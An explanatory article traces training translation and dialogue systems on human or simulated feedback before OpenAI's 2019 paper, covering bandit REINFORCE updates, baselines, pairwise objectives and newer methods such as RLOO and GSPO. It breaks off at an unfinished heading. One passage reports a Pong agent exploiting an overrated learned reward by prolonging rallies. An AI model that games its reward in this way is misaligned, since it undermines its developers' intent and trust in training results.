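# Learning from human feedback in academic machine translation and dialogue before OpenAI's 2019 language-model work

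## Translation models, human feedback and the question of priority

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers fit a second model to those judgements, then train the system to score well on it. In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a large pretrained language model, one that had already learned to predict the next word in ordinary text, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. By then, academic researchers had spent about four years training translation systems, and more recently chatbots, on judgements of the systems' own output. The question of priority is how much of OpenAI's method these researchers already had. The answer depends on how translation models learn and on what counts as human feedback.

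### How a translation model learns

A neural translation model writes its output one word at a time. At each step it takes in the source sentence and the words it has written so far, and it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these word probabilities:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

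Here $x$ is the source sentence, $y$ the translation, $T$ its length in words, $y_{<t}$ the words before position $t$, and $\theta$ the model's adjustable weights. Suppose the source is the German "Das Haus ist klein", and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.8, then "house" 0.9, "is" 0.9 and "small" 0.5. The probability of "the house is small" is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.32. If "little" has a probability of 0.3 at the last step, "the house is little" gets about 0.19. The rest of the probability is spread thinly over all the other word sequences the model could produce, and their number grows exponentially with sentence length.

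Researchers normally train such a model on a parallel corpus, a collection of source sentences each paired with a human translation, called the reference. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the summed log-probability of the references (maximum likelihood estimation). At each position, the model learns to give more probability to the word the translator chose. During training it predicts each word from the translator's earlier words, but in use it predicts from its own, including any mistakes. The resulting weakness, called exposure bias, was one reason some researchers brought reinforcement learning into translation in the mid-2010s. In her Heidelberg doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, Kreutzer (2020) distinguishes that line of research, which still relied on references, from her own group's attempt to improve translation without them. The distinction matters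 for priority because a paper that applies reinforcement learning to translation need not involve human feedback.

Reference translations are plentiful for parliamentary debates, patents and news commentary but scarce for many of the things people want translated, such as product titles in online shops, and new ones cost money. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) points out that both writing references and correcting machine output by hand, known as post-editing, take professional expertise. The slides for *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues) add that post-editing is slow, that editors sometimes rewrite a sentence from scratch or add and drop information, and that editors are not the system's real users. A shopper who could never write a professional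 translation may still be able to tell whether a product title makes sense. The Heidelberg group wanted translation systems to learn from that weaker kind of judgement.

Researchers also use references to measure translation quality. BLEU computes the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It combines these shares by a geometric mean and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. BLEU scores here run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. TER (Translation Error Rate) is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference (insertions, deletions, substitutions and moved phrases), divided by the length of the reference, so lower is better. Both scores measure resemblance to one particular human translation, so an output with "little" where the reference has "small" scores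 worse on both, even if readers would accept either word.

### Learning from a score instead of an answer

Training without references borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning. The model in training is the policy: a probability distribution over outputs given an input, which is exactly what the product above defines. The reward is a number $r(x, y)$ for an output $y$ to an input $x$, and training tries to raise its average over the translations the policy produces:

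$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,r(x, y)\,\right]$$

Several of the Heidelberg papers minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, which is equivalent with the sign reversed. In a neural model each word is a separate decision, but the reward usually comes only after the sentence is complete, so it does not directly show which words raised or lowered it.

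The source of the reward makes a large difference. Suppose a user reads a translated sentence and gives it three stars out of five. This is bandit feedback, because the developers get a score for the one translation the system produced, but no correct answer and no scores for the alternatives. With full-information feedback, a translator supplies a reference translation, and the developers can use it to compute a BLEU score for the displayed translation and any other candidate.

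The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines learns the payout only of the machine he plays, and has to divide his coins between the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) and machines he knows little about (exploration). Advertisers face the same problem when they choose which advertisement to display. The problem is much harder in translation, where each possible translation of a sentence is a separate "machine". Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) wrote in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* that nobody should expect learning from partial feedback to beat learning from references, and that the aim was to learn where references do not exist.

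### Three distinctions that are easy to blur

**Human and simulated feedback.** Much of the early research on "bandit feedback", in which the learner receives one score for one output, involved no human raters. Researchers simulated a rater by taking a corpus with reference translations, hiding the references from the learner, and returning the BLEU score of each translation as if a user had given it. Human ratings lack the perfect consistency of BLEU scores. A sentence has many correct translations, and Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) observe in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* that different people judge them differently for reasons of context and taste. Users also won't score large numbers of alternatives. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) state in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*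 that bandit learning for machine translation had until then been limited to simulation. A translation paper from 2016 or 2017 can therefore establish priority for an algorithm, but hardly for learning from people.

Users give explicit feedback on purpose. On eBay, shoppers who hovered over a translated product title saw the original and an invitation to rate the translation out of five stars. Researchers infer implicit feedback from users' behaviour. On the same site, a shopper might search in Spanish and click on a translated title, and the researchers treated the overlap between the query and the title as a sign of the translation's quality. Implicit feedback requires no extra effort from the user, but researchers have to assume what the behaviour means. Explicit feedback can also be ambiguous, since a shopper who gives two stars may be rating the product or its photograph. In dialogue,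 the usual implicit signals are the sentiment of the user's replies and the length of the conversation. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) preferred these signals in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, arguing that asking people to press a button does not scale.

The 2018 study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected both ratings and preferences. For ratings (cardinal feedback), raters saw a German sentence with one English translation and scored it on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". For preferences (ordinal feedback), they saw a German sentence with two English translations and chose the better one or "no preference". A preference only puts two outputs in order, so a rater can prefer one translation even when both are terrible. It also requires the rater to read two outputs, which departs somewhat from the usual idea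 of bandit feedback, where only one output is judged. In their first paper, Sokolov and colleagues called such two-point feedback twice as expensive and doubted that users would always provide it.

These distinctions are independent of one another. In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (2016), Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues trained a translation system on pairwise preferences three years before OpenAI's language-model work, but they used no human raters. They simulated every preference by comparing scores computed against hidden references.

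### The recipe, and its 2017 form

In outline, RLHF has three steps:

1. Let the policy produce outputs and ask people to judge them.
2. Fit a reward model to the judgements, so that it can predict a score for outputs nobody has judged.
3. Train the policy with reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model.

RLHF uses a reward model because people are slow to judge outputs. Reinforcement learning may need millions of scored outputs, and a reward model trained on a few thousand human judgements can supply the scores. The reward model also distinguishes RLHF from the simpler approach of using a user's star ratings directly as the reward. Developers can repeat the process, collecting new judgements as the policy changes.

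The best-known early version is by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. They had in mind tasks for which it is hard to write down a reward, like scrambling an egg, and for which a person may be unable to give a demonstration but can recognise success. Their raters watched two video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The reward model $\hat{r}$ assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, and the team fitted it so that the difference between the clips' totals predicts the choice:

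$$\hat{P}(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^1)}{\exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^1) + \exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^2)}$$

where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips and each sum runs over the moments of one clip. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores; chess ratings work in a similar way. Meanwhile the policy trained on the predicted rewards, its new behaviour supplied new clips for comparison, and the reward model went on learning.

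On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On seven Atari games, the team used 5,500 comparisons and the results were more mixed. The agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat a standard agent that could see the real score, apparently because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The exact figures call for some caution, because each benchmark result with human raters comes from a single training run and the authors supplied the backflip feedback themselves. But the team estimated that the method reduced human effort by roughly a factor of a thousand,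 and the saving would still be large if the figures were somewhat off.

Two findings by Christiano and colleagues bear directly on translation. When they trained the reward model only on comparisons gathered at the start, the policy drifted into behaviour that the reward model overrated. On Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely. They concluded that human feedback should continue throughout training. Companies with a translation system in daily use can seldom arrange this, and Kreutzer treats learning from a fixed log of old feedback as the realistic case. Christiano and colleagues also found people much more consistent at comparing than at scoring, and chose comparisons for that reason, whereas the 2018 Heidelberg rating study found similar levels of agreement for both.

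Christiano's team wrote that others had already considered the basic approach of learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimising it, and they cited work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014 as the closest precedent. Their list of earlier research on human ratings and rankings includes a 2012 paper on dialogue control by Sugiyama and colleagues. They claimed to have scaled the approach up to deep neural networks and to far more complex behaviour than anyone had taught from human feedback before, though their experiments did not involve language.

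### Who did what, and when

- **2015.** Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy present the first Heidelberg bandit paper, on an older, statistical kind of translation system with simulated feedback. (The copy now in circulation dates from January 2016.)
- **2016.** Two more Heidelberg papers follow, still with simulated feedback. Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) present the one on interactive language processing in Berlin in August, and the paper on stochastic structured prediction appears at the NeurIPS conference in Barcelona.
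- **2017.** In April Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler carry the method over to neural translation. Christiano's team publishes its work on games and robots the same year.
- **2018.** The Heidelberg researchers turn to real people, with the eBay study in April and the study of ratings and preferences in May. The May study includes a learned reward model.
- **July 2019.** Jaques and colleagues report on chatbots trained on their users' reactions.
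- **September 2019.** OpenAI's paper on language models appears.

The Heidelberg work came from Stefan Riezler's statistical language-processing group in the university's Department of Computational Linguistics. Artem Sokolov led the first papers and Julia Kreutzer, then a doctoral student, led most of the later ones, with partners at Orange Labs in France and at eBay. Natasha Jaques and Asma Ghandeharioun belonged to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that also included Rosalind Picard. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2017 paper on games and robots and OpenAI's 2019 paper, so the 2019 work descends directly from the earlier research.

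The groups knew of each other's research. Ziegler and colleagues cite the Heidelberg rating work and the MIT chatbots as experiments that used human evaluations as rewards. They also credit Jaques and her co-authors for the KL penalty, which discourages the policy's output distribution from moving away from that of the pretrained model. Kreutzer writes in her thesis that before her group's work there was "no prior work on RL from human feedback for MT". She has an interest in that claim, and it covers only machine translation. Still, five months before OpenAI's paper came out, Kreutzer (2019) presented reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from several types of human feedback in a talk at the University of Maryland, *Improving Neural Machine Translation with Human Feedback*. According to the notice for the talk, her research aimed to adapt models "to human preferences".

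OpenAI's paper therefore cannot have been the first to train a language system on human judgements. But its method combined a large pretrained language model, human comparisons, a learned reward model, reinforcement learning against that reward model, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Which of these had academic language research already used, and had anyone combined them?

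## Learning to translate from one score per translation

To learn from users, the Heidelberg group needed a training rule that could work from a single score for a single translation. Sokolov and colleagues proposed one in a 2015 paper and called it bandit structured prediction. (A "structured" output has many connected parts, like the words of a sentence.) They started from the expected loss, which translation researchers already minimised using reference translations.

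### From expected loss to a one-sample update

A loss $\Delta_y(y')$ measures how far a candidate translation $y'$ falls short of the reference $y$, from 0 for a perfect match to 1. The Heidelberg experiments of 2015 and 2016 used one minus the sentence's BLEU score, with BLEU on a scale of 0 to 1. The expected loss for a source sentence $x$ weights each candidate's loss by the probability the model gives it:

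$$L(\theta) = \sum_{y'} p_\theta(y' \mid x)\,\Delta_y(y')$$

Suppose a model has three candidate translations for a sentence, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their losses against the reference are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The expected loss is 0.70, and it would fall if the model moved probability from the first candidate to the other two. But developers need the reference to compute all three losses. A user who scores the second candidate supplies only its loss of 0.6, so the developers can't compute the expected loss.

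Sokolov and colleagues replaced the computed loss with the user's judgement. They dropped the subscript $y$ because the loss no longer depends on a fixed reference. This has the small benefit that several translations can have a loss of zero, since a user may be equally happy with "small" and "little".

The sum still includes translations that nobody has judged. Training, however, only needs the gradient of the sum, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, and a standard identity turns this gradient into an average over the model's own output:

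$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y) = \sum_{y} \Delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\Delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first step works because the user's opinion of a given translation doesn't depend on the weights. The second step uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which puts the probability $p$ back in front of each term. This makes the sum an average, which sampling can estimate. An estimate from a single sample is very rough, but it is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average.

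That gives the whole algorithm:

1. Take a source sentence $x$.
2. Sample a translation $\tilde{y}$ according to the model's probabilities.
3. Ask for its loss $\Delta(\tilde{y})$.
4. Change the weights by $-\gamma\,\Delta(\tilde{y})\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$, where $\gamma$ is the step size, and repeat.

The update in step 4 is an instance of REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. Step 2 provides exploration, because the model shows a variety of translations unless it puts nearly all its probability on one. In the older statistical systems of the first papers, each translation has a list of numerical features, such as a language model's fluency score, and $\nabla \log p$ is the sampled translation's features minus the average features of all candidates. In 2017, Kreutzer and colleagues used the same loop for neural models, with software computing the gradient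 through the network.

### What the convergence proof guarantees

Sokolov and colleagues proved that the procedure converges, using a 1973 theorem by Polyak and Tsypkin. The theorem requires that the expected loss is smooth in the weights, that the average update does not point in a direction that increases this loss, and that the expected squared size of the updates stays bounded. The step sizes must also have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do. Under these conditions, the expected loss settles to a fixed value and its gradient goes to zero.

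At a critical point, where the gradient is zero, small changes to the weights no longer lower the loss to first order, but a quite different set of weights might do much better. With BLEU as the measure, the loss surface has many critical points, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will reach. The result therefore depends heavily on starting from a reasonable system, as all the Heidelberg translation experiments did.

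The guarantee also assumes that sentences keep arriving from the same source. Under that assumption it covers unseen sentences too, but the 2015 experiment reused one set of 43,194 sentences for up to 100 passes. The guarantee does not limit how badly users fare while the system learns. Bandit theorists usually do this by bounding regret, the loss accumulated during learning compared with the best fixed choice, but Sokolov and colleagues deliberately studied convergence instead. Theorists have since returned to regret for structured outputs. *Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction* (2025) introduces a new gradient estimator because the learner never observes the correct output.

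In their 2016 NeurIPS paper, Sokolov and colleagues gave a bound on how many updates the algorithm needs to converge. The number needed to bring the expected squared size of the gradient below $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ and increases linearly with the variance of the updates. Each update requires a judgement, so a developer who wants to learn from people has good reason to reduce the variance.

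### Why a baseline helps

The three-candidate example shows where the variance comes from. The model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each candidate, called a logit, and raising one candidate's logit raises its probability and lowers the others. If the model samples the second candidate, the gradient of its log-probability is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for its own logit, −0.5 for the first and −0.2 for the third. With a loss of 0.6 and a step size of 1, the three logits change by +0.30, −0.42 and +0.12, and the probabilities become about 0.61, 0.18 and 0.21.

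This update is in the wrong direction. The second candidate is better than average, but its probability falls, while the first candidate, the worst of the three, gains the most probability. The algorithm receives only the second candidate's loss, 0.6, and any loss above zero lowers the sampled translation's probability. A perfect translation, with a loss of zero, produces no update.

Subtracting the average loss of 0.7 before multiplying changes the second candidate's loss to −0.1. The logits then change by −0.05, +0.07 and −0.02, so the update makes this better-than-average translation more likely. The table gives the logit changes for each translation the model might have sampled.

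| Sampled translation | Probability | Loss | Changes with the raw loss | Changes with the loss minus 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.40, +0.24, +0.16 | −0.05, +0.03, +0.02 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.30, −0.42, +0.12 | −0.05, +0.07, −0.02 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.30, +0.18, −0.48 | −0.05, −0.03, +0.08 |
| Weighted average | | 0.7 | −0.05, +0.03, +0.02 | −0.05, +0.03, +0.02 |

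Both versions have the same average update, which correctly moves the model away from the first candidate and towards the other two. With the raw loss, individual changes are up to nearly ten times as large as the biggest average change and partly cancel one another. With the loss minus 0.7, every possible update lowers the first candidate by exactly the right amount. The subtracted number is called a baseline. Subtracting it doesn't change the average update because probabilities sum to one, so the average of $\nabla \log p$ over the model's own samples is zero, and multiplying it by a constant still gives zero.

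A baseline is one kind of control variate, a device from simulation statistics. Take a noisy estimate $X$ and a second random quantity $Y$ that tends to rise and fall with it and has a known average, here zero. The difference $X - cY$ has the same average as $X$, but its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

which is smaller than $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ if the two are correlated strongly enough. Kreutzer and colleagues tried two control variates for neural translation. One was the baseline, computed as the running average of all losses so far. The other was $\nabla \log p$ itself, with a separate coefficient $c$ for every weight in the network. Their loss was the negative of a BLEU-like score, which reverses the problem in the example: without a baseline, every sampled translation gets a push upwards, including the bad ones. The running average added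 about one BLEU point or more in most comparisons, while the more elaborate method made little difference.

When the baseline is a running average of scores over all sentences, every translation of a difficult sentence may fall below it, and the update then makes even the best of them less likely. Comparing several translations of the same sentence avoids this, but someone has to judge them all.

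### Training directly on comparisons

Two of the Heidelberg papers from 2016 and the 2017 paper also train on comparisons. Sokolov and colleagues used comparisons because they expected people to find it easier to pick the better of two translations than to give a number, and because their first algorithm needed what they called "impractically many rounds" of feedback.

In the new objective, the thing sampled is a pair of translations. The model draws the first, $y_i$, in the normal way and the second, $y_j$, with the signs of all its weights reversed, which favours translations that it normally ranks low:

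$$p_w(\langle y_i, y_j \rangle \mid x) = p_w(y_i \mid x)\;p_{-w}(y_j \mid x)$$

The user then compares the two. In the binary version, if the user agrees with the model's order, the loss is 0 and the model doesn't change. If the user prefers the second translation, the loss is 1, and the update makes that pair less likely, which lowers the first translation and raises the second in the model's ranking. A continuous version uses the difference between the two translations' losses.

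Neural models need a modification, because a translation sampled entirely from reversed word scores is neither fluent nor related to the source. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore picked one position at random, drew only that word from the reversed distribution and drew the others normally. The result is a slightly damaged translation. The update is

$$-\gamma\,\Delta(\langle \tilde{y}_i, \tilde{y}_j \rangle)\left(\nabla_\theta \log p^{+}_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log p^{-}_\theta(\tilde{y}_j \mid x)\right)$$

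where $p^{+}$ is the normal distribution and $p^{-}$ the one with the reversed word. The authors argued that, under certain assumptions, the two terms tend to err in opposite directions and partly cancel, which lowers the variance much as a baseline does.

This method gave academic researchers an algorithm, by 2017, for training a neural language system on preferences. It has no reward model, so each update of the policy needs a new human comparison. A reward model would allow more updates from the same number of judgements.

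### Results with simulated feedback

Every experiment adapted a French-to-English system trained on European Parliament debates to another kind of text, usually news commentary. All the scores and comparisons were computed from reference translations hidden from the system, and later work raised doubts about how much gains from this simulated feedback show about learning from human raters.

In the 2015 experiment, an existing system supplied up to 5,000 candidate translations per sentence, and the learner adjusted the 15 weights used to rank them. BLEU rose from 25.79 to 27.05. For comparison, Sokolov and colleagues adapted a "dueling bandit" method, which makes a small random change to the weights and keeps it if the resulting translation is judged better. This method needs two judged translations per step and reached 27.31. The same translation system tuned on news text with reference translations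 reached 28.54.

Learning from a single score per translation therefore closed slightly less than half the gap, but it required far more feedback. Tuning the reference-based system took only 1,057 news sentences with references, whereas 100 passes over the bandit learner's training data would require more than four million scores.

The table compares the experiments. The "single scores" column for 2017 includes the running-average baseline, and the neural figures are for models that build words from smaller pieces.

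| Experiment | Before | Single scores | Comparisons | With references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015, reranking, news | 25.79 | 27.05 | 27.31 (dueling bandit) | 28.54 |
| 2016, reranking, news | 25.88 | 26.89 | 27.45 | 28.41 |
| 2016, full search, news | 26.51 | 26.67 | 27.33 | 28.31 |
| 2017, neural, news | 27.20 | 31.28 | 28.99 | 33.31 |
| 2017, neural, TED talks | 24.35 | 30.24 | 24.59 | 32.81 |

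In 2016, comparisons beat single scores on both quality and speed. For reranking, Sokolov and colleagues reported that comparisons took 1.2 million updates to reach their best model, while single scores took 3.8 million. When the system searched for new translations after every update, the figures were 115,000 and 370,000. They also tested a third objective, which should in theory converge faster than either because it is convex, but it was slower than comparisons in the experiment that searched after every update. In their NeurIPS paper, they attribute this to the high variance of its updates, which arises because the objective divides by the probability of the sampled translation, and that probability can be tiny. The variance was 35, compared with about 0.0003 for single scores and about 0.00004 for binary comparisons.

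In the neural experiments, single scores worked better than comparisons, reversing the earlier ranking. With single scores and a baseline, Kreutzer and colleagues gained 4.08 BLEU on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks, averaged over two runs. Without the baseline, the gains were 2.89 and 4.18. Comparisons gained at most 1.79 on news and nothing significant on TED talks, although they reached their best result on news after 8,000 to 22,000 updates, compared with several hundred thousand for single scores. On TED talks, the best step size for comparisons was a hundred times smaller than for single scores, and the models trained on comparisons scored almost the same on parliamentary text as before, so training had hardly changed them.

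The neural gains look much larger than the earlier ones partly because the neural models had more room to improve. Training on references raised the neural system's BLEU on news by 6.1 points, but raised the statistical system's by only 1.8 in the full-search experiment. The best bandit learner achieved about two thirds of that gain in the neural case and a little under half in the statistical one. The neural system also lost less of its earlier ability on parliamentary text when it learned from scores. Its BLEU there fell from 31.81 to 29.88, compared with 27.14 after training on news references.

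### The whole translation as one action

Sokolov and colleagues described their method as reinforcement learning with a single state, in which each action is a complete output. The log-probability of a translation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so the update multiplies every word's gradient by the same number. If a user gives "the house are small" a poor score, the model becomes less likely to write "the", "house" and "small" as well as "are". This seems wasteful, since a competent reader could have pointed to the one wrong word.

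The method is still correct without word-level credit. "The house" also appears in good translations, where the update goes in the other direction, and over many samples the unfair updates cancel. Needing many samples is a serious problem when each one takes a person's time. The user gives only one score per translation, so any division of it among the words is an estimate. Actor-critic methods train a second network to make that estimate, and its errors can bias the updates.

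*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the estimate is useful for large language models. Most of the team, which included Julia Kreutzer, worked at the AI company Cohere or its research lab. The standard algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action and trains a value network to judge unfinished responses. The team argued that this adds little because the reward arrives only at the end and the result of adding a token to a text is certain, so the problem reduces to a bandit problem with the whole response as one action. They credited that formulation to the 2017 Heidelberg paper and to a paper by Nguyen and colleagues that year.

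They trained models with about seven billion weights to summarise posts and to answer as a helpful and harmless assistant. GPT-4 compared each response with one from the original data, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to the same prompt and, for each response, uses the average reward of the others as the baseline.

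| Method | One action is | Summaries (Pythia) | Assistant (Pythia) | Assistant (Llama) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO, four samples | the response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | the response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient, learned baseline | a token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | a token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

Comparing the two middle rows is the most direct test of the objection, since both methods use simple policy gradients and differ mainly in whether they model unfinished responses. REINFORCE, with the same kind of baseline that Kreutzer and her co-authors used in 2017, did as well or slightly better. PPO's large deficit deserves less weight because its Llama responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for REINFORCE, so that run may have gone badly. The team also didn't check GPT-4's judgments against human ones.

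Ahmadian and colleagues also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that, like the 2017 pairwise objective, trains the policy on comparisons without a reward model. Unlike the Heidelberg method, DPO learns from pairs collected beforehand. Its win rates on the three tasks were 66.6, 39.0 and 61.9 per cent, higher than plain REINFORCE's on both assistant tasks but lower than RLOO's on all three.

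Earlier researchers had found REINFORCE too noisy for language, but Ahmadian and colleagues got it to work and attributed this to the starting model. A pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so samples differ less and the updates are less erratic. When they adjusted PPO to accept more variance in return for less bias, its reward improved steadily. This supports the Heidelberg practice of starting from a trained system. In the 2024 experiments, however, a reward model scored the samples, so extra samples required computing time but no human effort. Noise is a bigger problem for a researcher who collects one human score at a time, because each extra sample needs another human score.

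Much of the training of language models in 2025 and 2026 gives credit in the same way as the Heidelberg rule. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt. As *OPPO* (2026) describes it, every token in a response then gets the same number, the response's reward standardised against the group. GRPO does still treat tokens separately in one respect. Developers often take several updates on responses from a slightly older version of the model, and GRPO corrects for the difference token by token. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), from 2025, uses one correction for the entire response, the geometric mean of the token ratios, which *HISPO* (2026) writes as

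$$s(\theta) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{1/T}$$

*ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO at every stage of training AI agents, arguing that token-level corrections become unstable over long runs. But the correction may not be what helps. In experiments on mathematics problems, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports nearly identical learning curves with and without it, and attributes GSPO's success to its limit on how far a whole response can shift in one update. Other papers return explicitly to the bandit formulation. *SPPO* (2026) treats a complete chain of reasoning as one action and trains a value function only to estimate how solvable each prompt is, using that estimate as a baseline. *SeeUPO* (2026) also treats any single-turn task as a contextual bandit when the response is the action,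 and in longer conversations it treats each turn as an action.

The objection has nevertheless grown stronger as outputs have become longer. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) criticises GSPO for obscuring which tokens mattered, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls token-level credit an active research problem. Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 56 methods for assigning credit more finely, and regards equal credit for every token as a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. The neural translation system of 2017 had a limit of 50 words per sentence, whereas DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on hard competition problems and an agent's run can exceed 100,000. When every token gets equal credit, one wrong step early in such a long output brings the same penalty to dozens of correct steps after it.

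## What experiments with simulated raters showed

The Heidelberg gains of 2015 to 2017 all came from simulated raters. Researchers used them because they could supply millions of scores, and because anyone could rerun an experiment changing only the step size. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017), Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber also wanted to know whether learning from people was feasible before paying for a full user study.

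A simulated rater is perfectly consistent and never tires. Its score is also identical or nearly identical to the metric researchers later use to measure success. An improvement in BLEU after training on BLEU therefore shows that the algorithm works, but not that readers would notice the improvement. The scores also contain information a user wouldn't have, because each one depends on a professional translator's wording.

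### Imitating the faults of human raters

Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Maryland kept BLEU as the measure of true quality but distorted the scores before the system received them. They pretrained German-to-English and Chinese-to-English models on about 190,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. The models then sampled one translation for each of about 165,000 sentences and received one score for each translation.

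They used an advantage actor-critic algorithm, in which a second network, the critic, predicts the final score from the source sentence and the words written so far. The update for a sampled translation $\tilde{y}$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,r(x,\tilde{y}) - V(x,\tilde{y}_{<t})\,\right]\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tilde{y}_t \mid x, \tilde{y}_{<t})$$

where $V$ is the critic's prediction. Suppose the model writes "the house are small" and the score is 0.3. The critic predicts 0.6 until it sees "are", then 0.3. The words "the", "house" and "are" are each multiplied by −0.3, and "small" by 0. The critic therefore spares the word after the mistake but not the two words before it. Its errors don't change the average update, because $V$ depends only on earlier words and so works like a baseline.

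The team had first tried a critic that scored every possible next word, but couldn't get reasonable results. In the original version of that design, the critic had access to reference translations and received a reward after each word, neither of which bandit feedback provides.

The table shows the BLEU gains from one pass with undistorted scores alongside those from one pass with reference translations of the same sentences.

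| Starting model and feedback | German, training sentences | German, test | Chinese, training sentences | Chinese, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully pretrained, scores | 2.82 | 1.82 | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| Fully pretrained, references | 0.07 | 1.48 | 0.36 | 1.18 |
| Weakly pretrained, scores | 7.07 | 1.61 | 3.60 | 0.92 |
| Weakly pretrained, references | 2.94 | 3.94 | 1.11 | 2.31 |

On the test sentences, which did not overlap with the training data, learning from scores beat learning from references in only one of the four comparisons. Scores seem to win easily on the training sentences, but over 95 per cent of those sentences had already appeared in pretraining, with their references. The training columns also give the average score of sampled translations, which a model can raise just by sampling less randomly.

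Nguyen and colleagues then imitated three faults of human raters, one at a time.

| Fault | Distortion of a score $s$ between 0 and 1 | Effect on the gain on training sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse scale | Round to a fixed number of levels | No loss with six or more levels; still at least one BLEU point with two |
| Inconsistency | Add random noise, larger for middling scores | No loss at 20% of human variance; about 30% lower at the full human level |
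| Harshness or leniency | Replace $s$ with $s^\rho$ | At least 90% kept at most settings; up to 35% lower for the harshest rater |

The harshest simulated rater used $\rho = 4$, which turns a respectable score of 0.3 into 0.008 and leaves little difference between the scores of mediocre and bad translations. To simulate noise in the ratings, the team used 7,200 translations that several crowd workers had each rated. A translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily get an individual rating anywhere from 20 to 80.

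Inconsistency was the most damaging of the three. According to the paper's introduction, performance does not significantly degrade under realistic settings. That is hard to reconcile with losing 30 per cent of the gain when the simulated ratings varied as much as human ones. The real loss could be larger, since the crowd workers saw a reference translation and ordinary users would not. The simulated noise was also independent from one rating to the next, so it tended to cancel out over many sentences. If most raters share a bias, such as a preference for literal translations, more ratings will not remove it.

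The paper's abstract called machine translation a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback" two years before OpenAI's language-model paper. But no person rated the system's translations in these experiments.

### The 2017 shared task

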